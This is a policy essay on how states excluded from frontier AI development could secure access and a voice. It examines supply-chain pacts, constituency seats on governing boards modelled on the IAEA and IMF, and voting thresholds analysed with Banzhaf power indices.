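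It also suggests that the threats might hardly need to be credible, since its plan asks little of the US, which would keep most of the control. That is plausible, but it means that weak threats can win only small concessions. Other states would need a threat that Washington took seriously to get the US to give up its 52% of the votes or accept a foreign-controlled kill switch.

### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

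On 15 November the US signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories planned five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, but did not specify how they would carry out their commitments. Park's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026) adds that the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign a week later.

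The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025. By June its members included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan. Nearly every government with leverage over chip production is involved.

This could strengthen the allies. The US is courting them because it needs what they make, and Helberg describes the security of the technology as a shared responsibility. Governments that used to negotiate with Washington one at a time could use the working groups to agree on what they want.

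So far, though, the promises mostly favour the US. The signatories promised to do more to keep sensitive AI technology away from hostile actors. They didn't name China, but if the allies follow through, they will give up one of the strongest threats on Forethought's list, supplying China instead. In return, the original *Pax Silica Declaration* commits the partners only to "endeavor to provide access" to the technologies of the AI economy. Japan and the UK both lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and had no promise they could enforce. The US also announced a $250 million fund for minerals and manufacturing, about half the cost of one leading training run in 2025. It is unclear how much of that money Congress has approved. Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become the global default, which would leave the allies more dependent than they are now.

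The pact binds the allies loosely. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and a government that regretted signing could still hold back its exports. The allies could use the working groups to ask for a guaranteed minimum of access, several months' notice before any restriction, and a penalty if the US broke either promise. If the US refused, they would at least know that it expected their cooperation without offering its own in return.

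China objects to the San Francisco Declaration for its own reasons. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an exclusive small circle and insists a few countries can't set the limits of AI governance. An excluded state could make the same complaint about an arrangement between the US and China.

### Two powers and everyone else

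García Herrero thinks the US and China are already settling AI policy without other states. She takes their September summit as evidence that neither wants to slow down. China is catching up and has cheaper energy, so it won't accept a ceiling now, and Trump wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". The president of the European Commission had endorsed a slower pace and eight EU states had backed the call for control of frontier models, but she sees no sign that either affected the summit. She argues that "rules without leverage are not governance", and expects the two powers to manage incidents between themselves and each lead a club of followers, while Brussels regulates products that Europe doesn't make.

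Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more optimistic than García Herrero, though it doesn't respond to her directly. It argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology, talent and market scale to avoid subordination, and that their best opportunity is in industrial AI and robotics. García Herrero's argument that Europe lacks leverage also strangely omits ASML. She is right about who took part in the talks, and the Shenzhen summit in November strengthened that part of her case. Europe has leverage, but it won't change the outcome until some government is willing to accept the consequences of using it.

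### States with little to withhold

Most countries have no company as hard to replace as ASML. The Bennett School (2026) points out that states have different sources of leverage along the AI supply chain, from energy and raw materials to data and talent, so a few more of them may have something useful to bargain with. But many sell things that a leading state can buy elsewhere.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends, among other strategies, that states specialise in a part of the supply chain or align with the US or China. It also advises them to trade specialised capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed long-term access. A country without such capabilities can't make that trade, and the June order shows that even a good contract with an American company doesn't bind the American government.

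If every state bargains for itself, the Netherlands and Japan may get real protection while Bolivia and Malawi are only consulted. The protected states might then have little reason to object when a leading state mistreats the others, particularly if they share in the profits. Forethought wants outsiders to benefit partly so that they don't steal model weights, race ahead or attack data centres. That gives the leading states a reason to share benefits with countries that could do these things, but much less reason to be generous to countries that couldn't.

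States with leverage could protect the rest by insisting on general rights. For example, a treaty might give every member the best terms of access that any member receives. A leading state that broke its promise to Malawi would then also break its promise to the Netherlands. The chip-producing states would have to give up some private advantage, and the only clear reason for them to do so is that a larger group of beneficiaries is harder for a leading state to divide.

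### Why timing matters

Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that states that don't prepare could end up scrambling for access at the last moment, on whatever terms they can get. Even a state that bargains early can lose the rights it won if they are protected only by leverage that later disappears.

Excluded states that make chip equipment can threaten to stop supplying a leading state if it breaks a promise to give them access to frontier AI, but this threat weakens as the leading state builds its own factories. Suppose the leading state would lose 10 units from a stop in the first year of the agreement, and its new factories halve this loss every year. Suppose also that it would gain 3 units by cutting off access. The threat works for the first two years, when the leading state would lose 10 and then 5. In the third year it would lose only 2.5, so it would gain more than it lost by breaking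 its promise, although the treaty hasn't changed. It may have promised generously at the start because it expected this.

Suppose the equipment makers had used their strong first year to demand that the leading state deposit 4 with an outside body, which would pay it to them if they lost access. Breaking the promise would then cost the leading state at least 4 in every later year, more than the 3 it would gain. If the gain from a cut-off grew with the power of AI, the deposit would have to grow too. A working copy of the model on the equipment makers' own territory could serve the same purpose, provided they could run it without the leading state's help.

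Joining a shared project can reduce a state's leverage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that outside states could win access to model weights by threatening war or withholding chip components, but that this becomes less likely once a group of governments includes the whole supply chain. The chip-producing states should therefore settle their rights before they guarantee supplies or help to build factories elsewhere. If they accept a temporary deal and leave the permanent terms until after AGI, they will have much less to withhold when they negotiate those terms.

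## Giving excluded states seats on the governing board

The most common way to give excluded states a say is to put them on the board that runs the arrangement. The world has more than 190 states, too many for a board that has to meet often and decide quickly, so most would have to share seats.

### How states share a seat

A *constituency* is a group of states that shares one seat on a governing board. The seat's value to each state depends on who forms the group, who chooses its representative, how the representative votes and what help the representative gets.

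Under the IMF's Articles of Agreement, members elect the Executive Board's directors every two years. Large members such as the US and China each elect a director alone, and the others elect directors in groups. Regulations cap the votes a group can give to one candidate. A state that dislikes its group can join another at the next election if that group accepts it.

The IAEA's statute instead reserves board seats for eight areas of the world, without saying which states belong to each. According to Mayhew's history of the board, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), no area has to admit anyone, and a state without an area can't stand for election. Kazakhstan spent some 30 years trying to join one. In 2025 it announced it would run against the Philippines for the Far East group's seat, and after hasty negotiations the group let it in. Twelve of the agency's members still have no area.

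States that share a board seat usually rotate it. allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the governors of an African constituency at the IMF chose an Angolan to replace a Mozambican as director, for a two-year term. Rotation gives small states a turn, but directors leave at about the time they have learned the job.

At the IMF, a director who represents several states must cast all their votes as a unit. Suppose a board has four constituencies of 20 states, and each state has one vote. In three of them, 11 states support a proposal and 9 oppose it. In the fourth, all 20 oppose it. If the directors follow their majorities, the proposal wins by 60 votes to 20, although 47 of the 80 states oppose it. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, avoids this by letting a council member cast each state's votes separately.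 But a powerful state can then see how each government voted and pressure them one by one.

The IMF pays its directors, who work at its headquarters. Each has an alternate, and directors who represent large groups of countries can have two. The IMF says the board usually meets several times a week and works largely from papers by management and staff. IAEA governors are mostly ambassadors in Vienna, who rely on whatever staff their governments can afford. A large country can send nuclear physicists, while a small one may have a single diplomat covering several organisations.

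### Four boards compared

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, differs most from the others because it splits its voting seats equally between donors and recipients.

| Board | Voting seats | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 35 | 13 states designated as the most advanced in nuclear technology; 22 elected states |
| IMF | 25 | Large members alone; the others in groups |
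| GEF | 32 | 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries, 2 for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union |
| Global Fund | 20 | Donor side: 8 for governments, 1 for companies, 1 for foundations. Recipient side: 7 for governments, 3 for civil society |

The IAEA is the closest model for AI, because it reserves board seats for the states that lead in a dangerous technology. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any region not represented among the ten. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists the full board for 2025–26. Removing the 11 states elected in 2024 (IAEA (2024)) and the 11 elected in 2025 (IAEA (2025)) leaves the 13 designated members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South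 Africa, the UK and the US.

Every state on the board has one vote, and the 22 elected members outnumber the 13 designated ones. But elected members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately, while a designated state can stay for decades. The agency has about 180 members, of which roughly 155 belong to an area and aren't designated. If those states took equal turns at the 11 seats that open each year, each would serve one term every 14 years. The states that stay know the issues and remember the old bargains. Around 1970 the US itself described the board as having "11 de facto permanent members".

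The agency also never settled how to measure "most advanced". Mayhew describes a working group that tested six formulas for allocating seats and in 1988 declared the search for a single factor futile. In the 1990s, experts broadly agreed on the criteria for designation but not on how to weight them. The same dispute would arise over AI if the treaty left the definition for later, because every candidate would favour the measure on which it did best.

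A board's size can be just as hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved enlarging the board to 43 seats, but the change takes effect only when two thirds of them have formally accepted it. By 2025 that required acceptance by 120 states, and 68 had accepted. At two more a year, the remaining 52 would take 26 years, even if the agency admitted no new members. The members must also approve a list assigning every state to an area, and some governments consider that list too sensitive even to draft.

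The IMF can add a director without amending its Articles. It did so in 2024, when its 45 sub-Saharan members went from two constituencies to three (Business Today NG's *IMF expands executive board to 25*). Each of their directors then represented an average of 15 states, down from more than 22. Although adding a director this way is easier than amending the Articles, this was the board's first expansion since 1992, according to MyJoyOnline.

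The Global Fund's equal division of board seats is well justified for AI. Its recipients have half the seats although donors provide most of the money. Excluded states would have a stronger claim to half, since they would be giving up the right to build a technology themselves. The Global Fund puts companies and foundations on the donor side. But if an AI board gave frontier developers a seat on the excluded states' side, or let them pay for the civil society seats, the leading states could gain an informal majority despite the equal split.

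### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with a very different board. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, and their treaty would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would also apply to the US and China, so the treaty wouldn't reserve frontier AI for a few states, but those two would control the rules.

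They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves special inspections, and appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. It acts by consensus, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other states can attend the Council's deliberations and see the relevant secrets only if the Council chooses them.

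The vetoes prevent either the US or China from loosening the limits, rewriting the list of permitted training methods or installing a friendly director-general against the other's wishes. Neither would trust a body that the other could control, so they probably wouldn't sign without this or a similar protection.

Other states have no comparable protection. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Brazil would have no say over an American or Chinese run of the same size. The technical body can also exempt activities that its director-general considers safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit. If the US and China both wanted generous exemptions, each could allow the other's, and no other state could block them.

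Excluded states couldn't pressure the Council through its budget, because only Council members pay for it. If excluded states left the treaty in protest, they would lose access to AI chips and to any activity the treaty allows only under supervision.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as faster and more flexible. They expect it to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, which might let in the Netherlands or Japan but not most others. However, the director-general can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change stands for 30 days before it needs the Council's approval. A larger Council would have that month to discuss it, which weakens the case for staying small for the sake of speed. The treaty could add seats without vetoes, since giving every new member a veto would cause deadlock.

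The draft models its Council on the board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but 22 of that board's 35 seats are elected and none of the Council's are. It also suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would avoid a dispute with China over Taiwan's status, but Taiwan would have to accept inspections without a seat on the Council or a constituency to represent it.

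### When decisions are made before the meeting

A seat on a board is worth little if a few members settle everything beforehand. The IAEA's statute was drafted in a similar way. In 1956, 12 states negotiated a draft in Washington, including the composition of the board, and they defended their compromise when 86 states met in New York that autumn to adopt the statute. The draft treated Africa and the Middle East as one area. Liberia proposed guaranteeing each of them a seat and lost the vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed guaranteeing the combined area two seats and also failed, with a tied vote by one delegate's account.

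According to South Africa, the negotiators had reached an unwritten understanding that the area would get a second elected seat anyway. Morocco stood for that seat in the first election, in 1957, and lost. African candidates failed again in 1961 and 1962. As a stopgap, the board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend with every right except a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". An amendment that wrote three seats for Africa and the Middle East into the statute took effect in 1963, and Congo and Morocco joined the board that year. An AI treaty should put a group's seats in the text, because the states that made an informal promise may not control the election.

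Informal negotiation isn't always a bad sign. Forethought notes that formal votes are rare at both the IMF and the World Bank, and a board can reach consensus through real compromise. A better sign of trouble is that proposals arrive finished and rarely change after the excluded states see them. An outsider could check this by comparing first drafts with final decisions over a year or two.

The remedy is to circulate drafts early and let any director join the informal talks on a subject. This makes bargaining slower and more public, so the leading states may move it to private meetings elsewhere. Adding seats can make that more tempting. In the 1980s the US objected to a 44-seat IAEA board partly because consensus would be harder and members would rely more on deals between political blocs. Italy, Spain and others replied that a larger board would be more transparent. Both effects are plausible,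 but the one the US predicted probably gets stronger as a board grows, since 44 people can't easily negotiate a text together.

### When some members can't see the evidence

Directors can't judge a training run if the leading states withhold the test results. Typical warning signs are a confidential annex that only some directors may read and a summary written by the state whose conduct is in question.

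The leading states have a serious reason for secrecy. A stolen copy of the model weights can't be recovered, and details of how a model was trained could help a rival catch up. Each delegation given access also adds to the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a secret, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five delegations and 26% with 30.

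That is a good argument against giving 30 delegations the weights, but directors don't need the weights to decide whether a run should go ahead. They mainly need to know how much compute it will use, what the safety tests showed and who will have access to the model. Most of this could go to every director at little risk, though some test results might reveal how to make a weapon or attack a computer system and would need more protection.

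For the more sensitive material, an AI board could adapt the rules that Scher and colleagues wrote for inspectors. Under those rules, a technical body would see all the code and data for a monitored run, on site if necessary. A log would record who looked at what, and there would be safeguards against copying and a ban on inspectors taking data out of the building. The constituencies could appoint a few vetted experts to read the evidence under the same rules and tell the other directors whether the summary was accurate. If the US can accept Chinese inspectors in its data centres, it could probably accept an expert from Kenya or Chile.

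Vetting experts takes months, and a leading state could use it to reject anyone who asks awkward questions. Experts could also leak a training method from memory, without copying a file. The treaty should therefore let a leading state object to a particular expert but require it to accept another from the same constituency within a fixed time.

### When the director can't speak freely

Before 2024, each of the two sub-Saharan directors at the IMF represented more than 20 governments. A director who worked 48 weeks a year and divided the time equally could give about two weeks to each of 23 governments, or a little over three weeks to each of 15. The American director represents one government and can give it the whole year. If a director rarely sends governments a draft before a meeting, or always reports a single position for a group with obvious disagreements, most of the group no longer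 has a say.

Smaller constituencies help but require a larger board. More staff would help without adding seats. The board can also hear a state directly when its interests are at stake. The IMF's Articles, for example, let a member send a representative to any meeting about its own request or a matter that particularly affects it. This takes some of the board's time, but it matters a lot to a state about to lose access to frontier AI.

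A director may also stay quiet because their government depends on a leading state. In November 1990 Yemen, then a member of the UN Security Council, voted against authorising war with Iraq, and the US soon cut off about $70 million in aid. Under an AI arrangement, a leading state could also threaten, shortly before a vote, to restrict the country's access to its models. A director who votes against the group's written instructions, or changes position during talks on aid or access, may be under such pressure.

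The institution can pay the directors and their staff itself, and give them fixed terms so that a government under pressure can't suddenly recall them. But fixed terms also make it harder for a constituency to remove a bad director. Secret ballots would stop the leading state from checking whether its threat had worked, but the director's own constituency couldn't check the vote either. None of these measures protects the director's country from losing aid. It is safer to have several states with different patrons share each seat, so that no leading state can silence the whole group by threatening one government.

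### A specification for an AI board

Suppose the US and China are the leading states and about 190 states join. The treaty could then create the following board.

- Seats: There are 24. The US and China have one each. Up to six go to states that control an indispensable part of the chip supply chain or a large share of the world's compute, by a numerical test written into the treaty. The other 182 or so states form 16 constituencies with a maximum of 12 members. The board repeats the test every three years, and any of the six seats that no state qualifies for goes to a new constituency.
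- Appointment: The treaty assigns every member to a constituency from the first day, and a state may move if another group accepts it. Each constituency elects a director for three years and can dismiss that director only by a two-thirds vote of its members. Directors may split their group's votes. The institution pays each constituency for a five-person office. At $250,000 per person, the 16 offices would cost $20 million a year, about 0.3% of the projected price of one leading training run in 2028.
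- Information: All directors get the same papers at the same time, ten working days before a decision, or 24 hours in an emergency. The papers cover every large training run, its test results, any exemption and any serious incident. Six experts, chosen by the constituencies, can read the withheld evidence on site. A decision taken without the required papers lapses after 30 days.
- Agenda: Any four directors can put an item on the agenda, and the chair can't remove it. The leading state concerned must answer in writing, and the board must hold a recorded vote within 30 days if the four ask for one. A state directly affected by the item may attend and speak.

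The agenda rule goes further than the rules of the IAEA and the IMF. The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can propose matters to the board and request reports, but the board doesn't have to act on them. At the IMF, any 15 members can call a meeting of the Board of Governors, its highest body, but they can't make it adopt anything. A leading state could ignore a recorded vote of the AI board unless the treaty also made the state's training runs depend on the board's approval.

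## Choosing the voting rule

A treaty that requires a board to approve training runs must also set how many votes approval requires. Suppose the board has 24 seats and the excluded states' constituencies hold 16 of them, exactly two thirds. Under a two-thirds rule, the excluded states could approve or reject anything without a vote from any leading state, and the US and China would be unlikely to sign such a treaty. But if votes were allocated by each state's share of the world's compute, the US would have about 75% of them and could approve its own runs.

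Most international organisations use one of these rules or a combination of them:

- A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes.
- *Weighted voting* gives states different numbers of votes, usually by contribution or economic size.
- A *supermajority* is a larger share than half, such as two thirds or 85%.
- A *double majority* means that a proposal has to win two separate counts, for example one of states and one of money.
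- *Chamber voting* sorts the voters into groups with different interests and gives each group a way to block.

The treaty also has to specify whether its percentages are shares of all voting power or only of the votes cast. The IMF's special majorities are shares of total voting power, so a member that doesn't vote has the same effect as one that votes no. The Common Fund for Commodities, whose treaty Lexaris reproduces, counts only the votes for and against. A small state that is afraid to oppose a leading state openly can therefore help to block a decision by abstaining under the IMF's rule, but not under the Common Fund's.

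### Thresholds in existing treaties

Many IMF decisions take a simple majority of weighted votes. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the exceptions. Setting the Fund's interest charges or suspending a member's voting rights takes 70%. Expelling a member takes 85%, and so does changing the quotas, which largely determine how many votes each member has. According to Petróczy's *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), the US holds 16.49% of the votes, so the other members' combined 83.51% isn't enough for an 85% decision. The US is the only member that can block one alone. But if it broke its obligations, the others could suspend its voting rights without its consent. Its votes would then no longer count towards the total, so the others could also reach 85% and expel it.

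This veto depends on the exact threshold. The Fund's original Articles, printed in the US Statutes at Large, required 80% of the votes to change quotas, and at that threshold today's American share would be too small to block anything alone. At 85%, the US can also protect its veto, because a new division of quotas that pushed its share below 15% would need American votes to pass.

Amending the IMF's Articles of Agreement requires three fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment tied to the 2010 quota reform by January 2016. Without the American share of about 17%, the other 148 would have had about 77%, less than the required 85%, so the reform had to wait five years for the US Congress to approve it.

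The voting rule of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) protects both donors and recipients. Its council first looks for consensus, and if that fails, any member can demand a formal vote. According to the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a proposal then needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from donors of 60% of all contributions. Donors of more than 40% of the money can therefore block it, as can more than 40% of the countries, however poor they are. Contributions are cumulative, so a donor that stops paying keeps the votes it has already earned. An AI treaty that counted investment this way would favour the first big investor for many years.

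The Montreal Protocol's fund helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, if consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the states voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for help and a majority of the rest. Suppose 150 developing countries and 40 others vote. The developing countries could supply the required 127 votes alone, but they would still need 21 of the other 40. *Article 10* also reproduces a 1990 London amendment that applied the same two-group test to adjustments of the Protocol's limits on chemicals. Previously, the states in the majority had to account for at least half of total consumption, which protected only the big users.

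The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the deep ocean floor, has a council of 36 states divided into four chambers. Four states are large consumers or importers of the minerals, four are among the largest investors in seabed mining, and four are major exporters. The developing states elected to the other seats form the fourth chamber. Under the agreement the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1994, a decision on a question of substance needs the support of two thirds of the council. A majority of any chamber can block it, so three of the four investors can stop a decision that the other 33 states want.

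The Montreal fund requires a majority *in favour* in each group, while the Seabed Authority requires only that no chamber has a majority *against*. If a chamber splits two against two, the decision fails under the Montreal rule but can pass under the Seabed rule. In a chamber made up of just the US and China, either country could block a decision alone under the Montreal rule, but they could block it only together under the Seabed rule.

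### Intelsat's moving threshold

Early Intelsat is the closest precedent for an AI project with one dominant member. Its 1964 founding treaty gave members votes in proportion to their share of the costs (reprinted in UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The US had 61 of 100 votes, 15 European states together had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5.

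The US could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, prices, large contracts and the choice of satellites, a decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. In practice, this meant the US plus other members with at least 12.5 votes. The three non-European allies had only 8.5 in total, so the US needed some European support.

But if the committee didn't decide within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for the most urgent of these matters, which were the type, budgets, contracts and launches of the first satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the US no longer needed any European votes. The Europeans could delay the construction of the system by two months but couldn't stop it. The margin stayed at 12.5 for prices, new members' quotas and most other listed matters, so the Europeans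 could veto those if they voted together.

The Europeans could have lost even that veto. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the quotas, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. If newcomers had taken all 17%, the US would have had 50.6 votes, still a majority, and the Europeans 25.3. The US could then have got the extra 12.5 votes it needed from the newcomers. A state that negotiates a veto should therefore calculate whether the veto would survive the admission of new members.

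### How often a vote makes a difference

A state can have votes that never affect the outcome. In the early council of the European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each and Luxembourg had 1, and a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

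The *Banzhaf index* is a way to find such cases. A coalition here is any set of voters that might support a proposal, and with *n* voters there are 2ⁿ of them, including the empty one. A voter is *critical* in a coalition if the coalition wins with that voter and loses without it. The number of coalitions in which a voter is critical is its Banzhaf score, and

Banzhaf index = the voter's score ÷ the sum of all voters' scores.

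Petróczy calculated the index for all 191 members of the IMF. When a decision takes a simple majority, the US has 23.26% of the power with 16.49% of the votes. When it takes 85%, the US index is only 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's. The scores are equal because most coalitions that reach 85% do so narrowly, so losing Japan's 6% would also put them below the threshold. But only the US can block a decision that every other member supports. The index helps find useless votes but can hide a veto, so a designer has to look for vetoes separately.

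The index also treats all coalitions as equally likely, as if each government decided its vote by flipping a coin. Allies tend to vote together, so the figures are more useful for describing the rule than for predicting how votes will turn out.

A related measure, the share of all coalitions that can pass a decision, roughly indicates how prone a rule is to deadlock. For the IMF, it is about half under a simple majority, 26% at a threshold of 58%, and 20% at 60%. Petróczy recommends a threshold of 58% or 60% because the members' power then comes closest to their shares of the votes. This advice is useful if the vote shares are fair, but for frontier AI, excluded states would probably dispute the shares themselves.

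### Who would decide in "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes giving the US 52% of the votes, the eight other founders together 15%, countries in good standing 10% and later buyers 23%. A country is in good standing if it respects the limit on training runs and hasn't attacked a member. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need two thirds. These include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and how to enforce the treaty. Starting one of the project's own training runs isn't on the list, so the US could apparently do that alone, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

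If each of the four groups counts as one voter, there are 16 possible coalitions. Under a simple majority, the US wins with or without the other groups. It is critical in all eight coalitions that include it, and the other three groups score 0.

Under the two-thirds rule, six coalitions win:

| Coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| US, founders | 67 | US, founders |
| US, buyers | 75 | US, buyers |
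| US, founders, good standing | 77 | US, founders |
| US, good standing, buyers | 85 | US, buyers |
| US, founders, buyers | 90 | US |
| All four | 100 | US |

The scores are 6 for the US, 2 for the founders, 2 for the buyers and 0 for the countries in good standing, whose votes, like Luxembourg's, would never affect the outcome. This result is fragile because the US and the founders together pass the threshold by only a third of a percentage point. If one point moved from the founders to the countries in good standing, the US and the founders would have 66% and could no longer win by themselves, so the votes of the countries in good standing would start to count.

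Suppose the eight founders vote separately, with 1.875% each. If the later buyers side with the US, it has its two thirds. If they oppose it, the US needs another 14.67%. It can get that from all eight founders, or from three founders and the countries in good standing, which hold 10%. So when the buyers oppose the US, the countries in good standing decide the outcome if three to seven founders support it, which happens in 218 of the 256 ways the eight could vote. Across all 2,048 coalitions of the 11 voters, the index for the countries in good standing is 15%. Even that overstates their power, because it treats well over a hundred countries as one voter.

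In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, so any four could block one. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the founders chosen for their role in the chip supply chain, could together stop a deployment with only 7.5% of the votes. The condition would raise the eight smaller founders' combined index from 12% to 65%. But the governance clause of Forethought's draft treaty omits it, so a government that adopted the draft as written would lose the plan's strongest voting check on the US.

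### Votes that may not exist

The countries in good standing may have no votes. Forethought describes their 10% under the heading of vote distribution, but its draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members. Companies can also buy equity, but the draft explicitly denies them votes. It doesn't specify whether equity without votes counts towards the total from which the two thirds are calculated.

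If the 10% doesn't count, the US gains a lot. The total falls to 90 points, and a two-thirds majority falls to 60. If the buyers opposed the US, it would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, instead of all eight. If companies also bought 12 of the 23 points on sale, and those didn't count either, the total would fall to 78. The US's 52 points are exactly two thirds of that, so it could take every major decision alone, unless the condition about the founders applied.

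The US might have this power from the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so before the first sale there would be at most 77 votes, and the US would have 67.5% of them, just over two thirds. One sentence in the treaty could prevent this by requiring two thirds of *all* equity, including shares that are unsold or carry no votes.

### A double majority of leading and excluded states

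Suppose instead that a major decision needed two thirds of the members' votes and also a majority of the countries in good standing, with one vote per country. The members would have 90 votes in total, so to win two thirds of them the US would need either the buyers or five of the eight founders. The table compares this rule with the others. The four middle columns show each group's Banzhaf index as a rounded percentage, with the founders voting separately.

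| Rule | US | Eight other founders | Good standing | Later buyers | Coalitions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Two thirds | 52 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 36% |
| Two thirds and six of nine founders | 21 | 65 | 7 | 7 | 14% |
| Two thirds of members and half of excluded states | 31 | 25 | 31 | 14 | 17% |

The excluded states' index rises from 15% to 31%, the same as the US's. Nothing can pass without the support of both the US and a majority of the excluded states, so each side has a veto. The excluded states could stop a model from being deployed, but they couldn't order the US to give them access to it, lower its price or tighten a safety limit.

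The Seabed Authority's assembly, in which every member has a vote, has a similar weakness. On matters it shares with the council, it can accept the council's recommendation or send it back, but it can't substitute its own text. Wolfrum (1995) describes this division, in which one body proposes and another makes the final decision, as a specific feature of the Authority that the 1994 agreement significantly strengthened.

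Leading states are unlikely to sign a treaty that lets the excluded states impose new duties on them by vote. The excluded states should therefore get the benefits they care most about written into the treaty itself, where they can veto their removal. A right to affordable access that only a double majority can revoke is worth more to them than a right to propose such access every year and be outvoted.

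### What happens when a vote fails

Deadlock restrains a leading state if it needs approval to act, but protects it if others need a vote to stop it. Under the double majority, if all 11 voters flipped coins, 17% of proposals would pass. A training run would therefore go ahead 17% of the time if it needed approval, and 83% of the time if stopping it required a ban. The US could always block a ban on its own runs by refusing to vote for it.

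At the Seabed Authority, the default outcome can matter more than who sits on the council. Once the expert commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only by two thirds of its votes, including a majority in every chamber. Two of the four states in the investor chamber can therefore block a rejection, even if the other 34 council members vote for it. The plan also counts as approved if the council doesn't act within 60 days, unless it extends the deadline. An AI treaty with this rule would shift most of the board's power to whoever chose the technical experts.

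The GEF, by contrast, lets a few council members force a council decision on a project, but not block the project themselves. Its chief executive normally endorses projects without a council vote. But if four of the 32 council members think a project breaks the rules and ask for a review, the chief executive can endorse it only if the council finds that it complies.

Under Forethought's draft, whether a country is in good standing, and can therefore trade in AI with the project's members, is a major decision. The draft leaves open whether countries have good standing by default. If a country needs a two-thirds vote to gain it, the US can shut that country out alone, but if a country keeps it until two thirds vote to remove it, the US needs allies to shut it out.

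The defaults for appointments and budgets matter too. Forethought notes that a World Trade Organization ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body takes consensus, and the US blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. Since then, a losing state has been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. An AI treaty could guard against this by keeping inspectors and judges in office until someone replaces them, and by continuing last year's budget until the board agrees on a new one.

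Approvals should also expire. The excluded states can veto a permanent licence to train models only once, before it is granted. If licences lapse after six months, those states can veto renewal twice a year, so the leading state has more to lose by mistreating them between votes.

### Which decisions suit which rule

Applying the most protective voting rule to every decision would be a mistake, because vetoes can also do harm. A deadlocked board may fail to approve a safety fix, and a leading state that loses every vote has more reason to leave. States can use a veto to extract concessions unrelated to AI. Excluded states also suffer if a deadlock delays a model that they need for medicine or to defend their own computer systems.

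For the board with 24 seats, something like this seems reasonable, with the 16 constituencies as the excluded side and the US and China as the leading side:

| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, test methods, meeting rules | Simple majority of the board | The existing rules continue |
| Annual budget | 60% of the board and of contributions | Last year's budget continues |
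| A large training run or deployment | Majority of the excluded side, and not both leading states opposed | It may not start |
| An emergency pause | Any four directors | The run continues |
| Extending the pause beyond 30 days | Simple majority of the board | The run resumes |
| Loosening a safety limit | Two thirds of the excluded side and both leading states | The limit stays |
| Ending a country's access | Two thirds of the excluded side and both leading states | Access continues |
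| Changing the voting rules | Two thirds of the excluded side and both leading states | The old rules stay |

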